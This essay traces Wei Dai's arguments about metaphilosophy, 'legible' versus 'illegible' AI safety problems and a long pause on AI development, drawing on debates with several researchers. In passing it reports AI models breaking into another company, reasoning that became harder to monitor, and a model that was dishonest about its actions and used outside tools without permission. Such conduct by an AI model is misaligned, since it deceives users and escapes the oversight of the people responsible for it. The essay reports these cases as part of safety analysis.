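- Person C keeps metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while working mostly on other AI safety topics.
- Person D thinks the problem is important and too neglected, but is better suited to getting AI to do what its users intend.

Dai thought this was far from "humanity has got this handled". Each choice may make sense for the person who made it, but together the choices leave the work undone. A and B are also relying on one forecast and one untested idea. Dai himself had considered funding a prize or grants but was disinclined to, partly because he wanted the ideas to attract people on their merits.

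A commenter who had gone to graduate school in philosophy thought that perhaps a few hundred people a year do take Dai's path and become philosophy graduate students, but then settle for good publications in some sub-field. One professor had a theory that authors should not mention an interesting flaw in their own argument, because a reviewer who spots it will see an easy paper to write in reply and be more inclined to recommend publication.

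The longest criticism came from Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, who said he had a deep interest in the topic. He thought "metaphilosophy" was so broad that anyone who thinks hard enough about anything will reach it, and he was not sure the word described a real problem. He suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. Dai had also considered this possibility and wished more people would study it. Another commenter argued that if philosophy has no right answers, people can't leave it to AI to find them, so they need to decide which approaches they endorse before they hand over to something smarter. Leahy granted that this was "not an unreasonable position".

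Leahy also thought that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they keep checking them against the world. He expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking hard in isolation. Just as physicists need particle accelerators, he argued, people who want to understand philosophy need to create institutions, build technology and persuade others. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, and who had succeeded that way before. Leahy answered that the experience had made him far less confused about practical decisions and his own values, but he did not name a philosophical question it had settled. His view that abstract reasoning needs checking against the world fits what Dai had told Shah in 2019, that philosophers have nothing comparable to experiments. His claim that building a company can fill that gap is less convincing,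 because learning whether customers will pay is little help in deciding whether insects deserve moral concern.

Leahy considered metaphilosophy important but less urgent than regulation and AI safety, since he expected everyone to die without very rapid progress on those. Dai replied that, from a selfish point of view, extinction scared him a bit less than surviving into a dystopia run by a superintelligence that was aligned only in some narrow technical sense. Leahy thought such outcomes extremely unlikely. He wanted to gain time first, for example through a legal limit on the computing power used to train an AI model, and said the extra time would help philosophy too.

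Dai saw a problem with this plan. Most campaigns to slow AI down were based on the danger that an AI will deceive people and take over. If researchers remove that danger, or appear to, the reason for the pause disappears. The earlier they do so, the less time is left to work on the other problems.

### Philosophers who chose other work

In October 2025 Dai asked a philosopher why so few philosophers worked on alignment. A few philosophers had told him that his 2019 list was helpful or that they would think about working on some of the problems, but after six years he knew of no concrete follow-up. The only philosopher he could name who worked on alignment was Amanda Askell, who works at the AI company Anthropic.

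The answer was that 99 percent of academic philosophers had never heard of these problems and probably would not change fields if they had. Maybe 50 were interested in AI safety or effective altruism. Some of those, including MacAskill and Joe Carlsmith, had worked on several of Dai's topics. Others had not seen the list or were not convinced that its problems were the best use of their time. They also saw little sign that people in AI wanted such work or would use it when deploying a model. Dai compared the situation to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists.

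Another philosopher, who had switched to AI safety full time, had seriously considered working on the kinds of questions on the list but chose other work. Understanding any one of them takes reading at least ten papers, and answering it probably takes writing a book. Other philosophers will then reject the answer because their most basic intuitions differ. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle ethics and metaethics, and persuaded very few of his colleagues. In population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people, there are proofs that every possible theory has some unwelcome implication.

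This philosopher agreed that the questions were very important, but hoped to use AI assistants to map the arguments on each side, the replies, and the replies to those replies. Dai objected that such a map grows exponentially. (If every argument draws three replies, the tenth round alone has about 59,000.) Philosophers who have read the same literature also reach different conclusions, so a bigger literature need not bring agreement.

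Dai conceded that many of the problems were very hard and probably not the best thing for an individual to work on. In 2019 he had hoped that a significant fraction of all philosophers would join in when the time came, so he tried to make the list complete instead of ranking it. The two philosophers' answers support his claim that the work is neglected, and the one who had switched fields agreed that it was important. The reasons they gave explain this neglect better than ignorance does. People who knew the problems stayed away because they expected to make no progress or expected nobody to use the results.

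Head counts are a rough check on how neglected the work is. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 49 non-technical organizations, in fields such as policy, governance and advocacy, had 500 full-time workers, and that this number was growing by about 30 percent a year. Technical organizations had about 600. A 2022 estimate was 100 non-technical workers and 300 technical ones. Growth of 30 percent a year multiplies a number by only 2.2 in three years, so part of the apparent fivefold rise in non-technical workers probably comes from better counting.

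Even so, non-technical work makes up almost half of the field, which makes it harder to argue that strategy is as neglected as it was in 2013. But much of this work may be about passing laws and winning support, and the total doesn't show how many people are asking which path to aim for. It is easier to show that philosophy is neglected, since there are only fifty interested philosophers, few of them full time, compared with 1,100 full-time workers.

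### Problems that leaders can see

Dai had been asking for more philosophers in the field for years, so he wondered why he felt bad that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Soon after this exchange, he woke up with a new argument that answered the question, and he published it that day as *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025).

A safety problem is "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can recognize it and are therefore unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, until the problem looks solved. An "illegible" problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well go ahead without a solution. Dai noted that legibility is a matter of degree. If leaders do wait for solutions to the legible problems, anyone who solves one brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Work on legible problems may therefore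 do little good, or even do harm.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each year there is a 5 percent chance that somebody solves a certain illegible problem. If leaders deploy advanced AI in year 10, the chance that somebody has solved it by then is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent. If researchers solve the last legible problem early and leaders therefore deploy in year 6, the chance falls to $1 - 0.95^{6}$, or about 26 percent. But if leaders would deploy in year 6 regardless, solving the legible problem removes a danger without reducing the chance that somebody solves the illegible one in time.

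Whether solving the legible problem early does harm therefore depends on how likely leaders are to wait. To continue the example, suppose that a good outcome requires solving the illegible problem, and that deploying with the legible problem unsolved halves the chance of a good outcome. Without an early solution to the legible problem, that chance is 40 percent if leaders wait and 13 percent if they don't. With one, it is 26 percent either way. The early solution is harmful only if leaders are more likely than not to wait.

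Dai concluded that the most valuable work is to make illegible problems legible, which he thought "almost as good" as solving them because leaders will then hold off. He thought working directly on a solution to an illegible problem was less promising, since companies are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they can't see. He warned that work on a problem can turn from helpful to harmful once leaders recognize the problem, if other illegible problems remain. He applied this warning even to MIRI, which by then was trying to persuade the public of the danger. He thought MIRI focused too much on takeover by misaligned AI, which left it open to the problem he had described to Leahy.

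When readers asked for examples, Dai said that for most AI companies, the legible problems include stopping a model from helping terrorists or from announcing a wish to exterminate humanity. He was reluctant to give illegible ones because he thought most people would not understand them or would dismiss them. A few days later he gave a list anyway, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). It includes the corruption of human values by power or manipulation, and the possibility that human morality is largely a product of contests for status. He doubted that even the greatest plausible effort could make every problem on the list legible to the people who matter. He suggested that it might be better to convince leaders that important problems they can't see probably exist.

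One commenter suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and worried that Dai would draw scarce talent away from urgent work into "fruitless navel-gazing". Dai's argument can't show whether the neglect is justified, because leaders will ignore a real problem they don't understand much as they would an imaginary one.

Dai was struck that in two or three decades nobody seemed to have written down something so simple, and took this as a sign of how bad humans are at strategic thinking. A reader replied that a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris contained the core of the idea, and Dai himself had made much the same point to Leahy that year. The reader thought the real disagreement was about which problems are legible. Dai sees most technical safety work as already legible. Many technical researchers think they are working on problems that executives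 can't yet see but will as AI improves, so it makes sense to have solutions ready by then.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected that work on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. He was not very worried that it would bring deployment forward. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Raters can reward only what looks good to them, so a model may learn to make mistakes they won't notice. Wentworth was also suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't do something plainly good because others will respond badly. Dai pointed out that people who build more capable AI could defend their work in the same way, since a dangerous system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

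Dai cited Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, for the counterargument that a less legible problem may depend on a more legible one. For example, researchers may need to practice aligning today's models before they can find methods that keep working on far more capable ones. Dai questioned how strong this dependence is, and asked whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Such problems may exist, but that doesn't show that work on the prerequisite is harmful.

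Another commenter thought the argument failed in Carlsmith's own case. The commenter said that if Carlsmith did not help write Anthropic's model spec, which sets out how its AI should behave, the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. The commenter added that problems become easier to solve as they become legible, because researchers can then run experiments on them. This is a strong objection because Dai's comparison assumed that the two kinds of work were equally tractable.

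### Whether leaders wait

Several readers doubted that leaders stop for problems they can see. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered that his argument still holds if "legible" problems are replaced with problems that are likely to delay deployment. This change keeps the argument valid, but if few problems delay deployment, the argument applies to little of the work that safety researchers do.

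A partial test came in the summer of 2026, when some of OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and OpenAI did not find out for a week, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, restarting one on August 28. The release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, slipped by some weeks. A reader of Dai's post had pointed out that a disaster could begin during training or testing, before deployment. The break-in was a small example of this, and it interrupted development as well as release once the problem was visible.

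Yet OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September with another visible problem unsolved. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, although OpenAI called the model its most aligned to date.

Later that month OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff (2026), who reported her comments in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called the cancellation rare.

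This is evidence for Dai's assumption, since OpenAI gave up a more capable model because of problems it could see. But the delay was short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). At the rate in the invented example, two extra months raise the chance that somebody solves an illegible problem by less than one percentage point, though repeated delays would add up. After the cancellation, OpenAI planned to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. If those models have to pass similar tests, researchers who make them more honest also speed up their release, as Dai feared, but in this case probably by weeks or months.

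## 2025 and 2026: a long pause, or AI that can do philosophy?

Dai's preferred plan is to pause AI development, perhaps for several decades, and raise human intelligence in the meantime. He proposed something similar in 2011, but he now bases his argument more on the philosophical problems, which are his reason for thinking that humanity needs that much time.

### Looking back on the race

In 2025 Dai listed three of Yudkowsky's ideas that he thought were still harming the field:

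- The main plan should be to race to build a Friendly AI before anyone builds an unfriendly one.
- Metaethics is solved, which leaves decision theory as the most important open philosophical problem in AI safety.
- Academic philosophers are not very good at their jobs, but the problems aren't that hard, so alignment researchers can solve them along the way.

Dai agreed that academic philosophy has flaws, but he thought philosophical problems really are hard. He saw the shortage of competent philosophers as another sign that humanity isn't ready for advanced AI, and he didn't think it entitled AI researchers to rely on their own philosophical opinions. He suspected that he hadn't argued hard enough against some of these ideas because they had benefited him by making his interest in decision theory central to the field. He added that Yudkowsky was now trying hard to change the first of them.

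A researcher in the thread strongly disagreed, arguing that somebody has to build a Friendly AI before anybody builds an unfriendly one, and that people can do this while also trying to ban the unfriendly kind. The researcher used "racing" to mean going as fast as possible in cooperation with others. Another commenter replied that even if a Friendly AI has to come first, building it need not be plan A, the plan that gets the most resources. This commenter thought OpenAI had made the same mistake when it drifted from making sure that AI benefits everyone to being the company that builds it.

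The researcher mainly argued that even very successful governance only gains time. It won't shut AI down forever, so the final solution has to be technical. Dai can agree that governance gains time, since time is what he is asking for. But the final solution has to be technical only if technical research can also answer the philosophical questions. The researcher thought it could, because theoretical computer science restates them in a form people can make progress on. A critic answered that the restatement removes whatever made people care about the questions. The universal prior supports both views. It turned a vague question about learning from experience into a precise one, but it left out the uncomputable machines that puzzled Dai.

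Dai wrote about the race again in a longer post in December 2025. One commenter objected that showing a plan is bad isn't enough, because the alternative may be worse. If the alternative is that nobody builds superintelligence, the commenter argued, the comparison depends on whether that is feasible. The commenter understood Yudkowsky's current view to be that it isn't, and that people can hope for at most an extra decade or two, after which they will still need another plan.

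The comments also raised doubts about whether the Institute's plan had sped up the race. Demis Hassabis probably expected the Institute to fail, so he probably didn't found DeepMind to beat it to superintelligence. Yudkowsky's talks and introductions may have helped AI companies, but he could have given those talks without planning to build anything. If this is right, the plan did less harm than Dai feared in 2011, though it may still have taken effort away from better plans.

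### What could take decades

Dai thought that early AI safety researchers had made a clear mistake by not stressing that alignment might be impossible to solve in time without a long pause. He saw others about to repeat it with dangers that don't involve an AI takeover, and gave three examples:

- Treating AIs well may require an understanding of consciousness.
- The economics of advanced AI may favor concentrated power so strongly that there is no good remedy.
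- Protecting people from manipulation by AI may require solving metaphilosophy. Judging by metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics, this could take several decades at least.

He wanted people to say at the start that the problem needs a pause, because this becomes harder to admit once their income and reputation depend on having a promising approach.

One reader thought consciousness was close to solved. The reader proposed encoding both physical systems and experiences as strings of symbols. In this proposal, the shorter the program that turns a system's description into an experience's description, the more the system has that experience. Another participant asked how any encoding could cover all possible experiences and show which ones are bad. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. This matters little in ordinary prediction, because enough data will correct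 a poor choice of language. But nobody can observe whether a machine has an experience, so no data would correct a poor choice here.

Other readers doubted that decades would be enough. People have tried for centuries to ensure that those who act for others serve those others' interests, and powerful AI makes this harder. One reader expected governments to agree to a "speed bump" at most. The slow history of philosophy suggests that these problems will take a long time, but it doesn't put an upper limit on how long. If there is no good remedy for concentrated power, a pause would only delay that concentration.

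On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter suggested that a pause might do ten times as much good later, when AI can help with the problems. Dai asked why there could be only one pause. He argued that an early pause would create institutions and a precedent for the next, and that people could use it to make AI better at philosophy. Without that work, he expected the AIs available during a later pause to speed up coding, science and the manipulation of people much more than philosophy. They might even slow philosophy down, by generating plausible arguments faster than they make real progress or by convincing people that their own bad ideas are good.

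Dai was surprised that MacAskill preferred the later pause. MacAskill estimated that, if humanity survives, the future will have on average only 5 to 10 percent of the value it could have. Dai was similarly pessimistic and argued that many chances to improve the future will come early in the transition to advanced AI, while few people are ready to take them. Dai's case for pausing now assumes that a first pause makes a second easier. A first pause might instead use up the public's patience, and neither side had evidence about which is more likely.

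### Teaching AI to extend human concepts

The main alternative to waiting is to have AI do the philosophy. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) explains what this would take. People know how to apply concepts such as honesty in familiar situations, and philosophy helps them extend those concepts to unfamiliar ones. Advanced AI will face many situations that no human has faced, including some that its users can't understand. Carlsmith wants it to extend human concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection. He says "human-like" instead of "correct" because some questions, such as whether it is acceptable to experiment on pigs, may have no objectively right answer, though people can still care how an AI answers them.

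Carlsmith separates the ability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects the ability to come eventually, since an AI that is better than humans at everything will be better at philosophy too. He worries more about the disposition, because an AI could know exactly what people would conclude about honesty and still follow some other standard.

Carlsmith also thinks that people sometimes exaggerate how much philosophy alignment needs. An AI doesn't need subtle ethics to see that people don't want it to kill everyone or lie about its motives. When it is unsure about something less serious, it can often ask. Humanity has never known its whole path in advance and only needs to take the next few steps well. He would therefore first build AIs that don't go rogue and then use them to work on the harder questions, much as Shah proposed in 2019.

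The question of what counts as manipulation may need an answer before then. Suppose an AI can predict that its user will say yes if it explains a choice one way and no if it explains it another way. Asking the user which explanation to give raises the same problem. Philosophers have no good account of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and the AIs that help with alignment research will already be able to manipulate the researchers. Carlsmith concedes a good deal to Dai by allowing that at least one hard philosophical problem may need an answer before AI can safely help with the rest. One commenter thought that a world that already faced this problem would be "absurdly dangerous".

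Carlsmith proposes training AI on excellent examples of people reasoning through real decisions, and using AI to help people judge philosophy they couldn't have produced themselves. He would also let AIs reflect on their values, and perhaps modify themselves, in contained experiments to see what they conclude.

Dai answered with his 2019 objections that philosophy has no firmer check than human judgment and that an AI may learn only a superficial imitation. He added that human feedback is slow and expensive, and that methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors had so far seemed underwhelming.

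He also raised a problem that he had not yet written a post about. Philosophers disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong, so developers who teach AI every tradition also pass on the mistakes, but if they teach it only one, they impose that tradition on everybody else.

Dai feared that AI would overtake humans in most fields while its philosophy lagged, and that it would then be too late to stop. He later saw a slim chance of avoiding this if the AIs themselves realized that they were bad at philosophy and that this was a reason to pause. He expected them to lack this strategic sense by default, but thought that lack might be easier to fix than their weakness in philosophy.

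He gave a similar answer when somebody asked what he would have AIs work on if no pause were possible and he had $1 billion to spend. He said that good strategic advice might then matter more than good philosophy, and that he could begin by asking an AI what to do with the money. But the people in charge might not think to ask, or might not believe the answer.

### Using AI to grade AI

Carlsmith hopes to go beyond what human judges can assess. *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), by the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes two ways to attempt this. The blogger wrote it as a guest of the research organization Forethought.

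In the first, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and developers use the grades to make the AIs better. Those AIs then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. This works if judges can recognize philosophy somewhat better than their own, the way many people can tell that Derek Parfit's work is very good without being able to match it.

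The ladder can fail if small errors build up. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation has a 90 percent chance of passing on sound standards and that later generations can't repair a mistake. The chance that the standards are still sound after ten generations is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent. Forethought's Fin Moorhouse also doubted, on the organization's podcast, that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to.

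Judging may not be easier than doing, either. A reader can check a mathematical proof line by line, but to confirm that a chess move is the best one, a player has to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. That is as hard as finding the move. In a discussion of Dai's views, a commenter suggested that philosophy may be similar. A good argument $X$ has to survive every objection $X_1$ because there is some answer $X_2$ that itself survives every further objection $X_3$:

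$$\exists X\;\forall X_1\;\exists X_2\;\forall X_3\ldots$$

Another commenter replied that useful knowledge is nearly always easier to check than to discover, and that endless rounds of argument wouldn't count as progress anyway. The ladder works only if philosophical knowledge is also easier to check than to discover, and centuries of disagreement among able philosophers are some evidence that it isn't.

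The second method comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, another to simple general principles. The developers would test them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then trust the answers the most successful ones give to moral and philosophical questions.

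This avoids having people grade philosophy, but the test may not show which AIs reason well about it. Two AIs could forecast equally well and still disagree about whether insects deserve moral concern, because one trusts an intuition that the other rejects. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that reasoning that works for checkable questions may fail for others, but thinks no other method does better. A reader of Forethought's newsletter still found the objection persuasive. If the best available method is unreliable, that could equally be a reason to wait.

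Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that the world could build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. This estimate is about what is possible in principle and includes no date, so it is compatible with Dai's fear that the answers will come too late. The author is more confident that AI will get closer to the truth than humans do, but expects that the world would probably still lose most of the future's potential value if AIs became only somewhat better than the best human philosophers.

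### Is philosophy different from science?

Dai's objection to plans like these goes back at least to 2023. He wrote then that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the two seem to use different methods. He therefore found it "suspicious" to assume that the same AI techniques would work equally well for both.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) contrasts this with the views of Williamson, an Oxford philosopher. Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one. He thinks it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and that it advances through small contributions from thousands of people. If so, an AI that can do the other sciences should also be able to do philosophy, and many copies could work on parts of a problem at once. The post's author had leaned toward Williamson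 six months earlier, but now thought, without much confidence, that Dai was more likely to be right.

Dai treats philosophy as different because it has nothing like set theory and logic in mathematics, or Solomonoff's method of prediction in science, imperfect as those are. A commenter wrote that, in practice, an AI that believes two plus two is five won't accomplish much, but one that adopts a terrible moral creed may never run into anything that corrects it. This difference matters more for Dai's argument than whether philosophy counts as a science.

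AI's mathematical proofs in 2026 show how fast progress can be when a computer can check the answers. They support part of each side's case. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to make quick progress in philosophy because philosophy needs no experiments, and mathematics mostly needs none either. Dai has called it plausible that AI could speed up philosophy and strategy more than science for the same reason. But no computer can check a moral argument the way it checks a proof. The proofs also don't show whether philosophy is lagging, since solved philosophical problems are harder to count than solved mathematical ones.

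### How much effort it deserves

In June 2026 Moorhouse interviewed Dai for Forethought's podcast. They discussed whether AI's wisdom will inevitably lag behind its skill at coding and science, and whether a good future requires people to agree on philosophy or whether well-designed institutions would let them live with unsolved philosophical problems. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dai had doubted that better public deliberation would be enough, because people disagree about which arguments are better. He thought it would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy convincing enough to win everybody over. No philosophical theory of comparable importance has ever done that.

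In a July 2026 dispute over this, one commenter thought that Dai's goal was either impossible or out of reach until superintelligence arrives. The commenter argued that people with different values can trade, and guessed that philosophy and politics together could secure 80 to 90 percent of the future's value far more easily than all of it. On this view, metaphilosophy should take on much narrower questions. The commenter worried that people would otherwise set themselves a problem with no solution and use it to justify a measure like a pause, despite the serious downsides.

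A commenter on the other side asked only for a mixed portfolio, in which most people would work on problems that look tractable but somebody would prepare for the possibility that the whole approach is wrong. The commenter asked whether even one full-time person was too many, and argued that narrowing the subject too early would lead back to the strategies it was supposed to offer an alternative to. The commenter also disliked the word "metaphilosophy", partly because Plato, Kant and many others had already done it and partly because people tend to avoid anyone who uses the word.

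Assigning one person to the philosophical problems is easy to justify even if success is unlikely, because one person is less than a tenth of a percent of the 1,100 full-time workers in the 2025 estimate. But a pause of several decades would delay whatever good AI can do, so it needs much stronger evidence that the problems must be solved and that people would solve them with the extra time.

### Ninety days or several decades

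A much shorter delay would be easier to arrange. For example, developers could be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and a government could have the power to block training runs it considered too risky.

Ninety days may be enough to test a model for known dangers, but it is very little time for philosophy. If somebody has a 5 percent chance each year of solving a problem, as in the invented example about legible problems, the chance of a solution is about 1.3 percent within 90 days and about 64 percent within twenty years.

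If Dai is right that one pause makes the next one easier, rules like these could still help him, because a government that can block a training run for safety reasons has some of what it needs to enforce a longer pause. But the rules would have to let the government keep blocking training even after a model had passed its tests, on the grounds that nobody yet understands consciousness or manipulation well enough.
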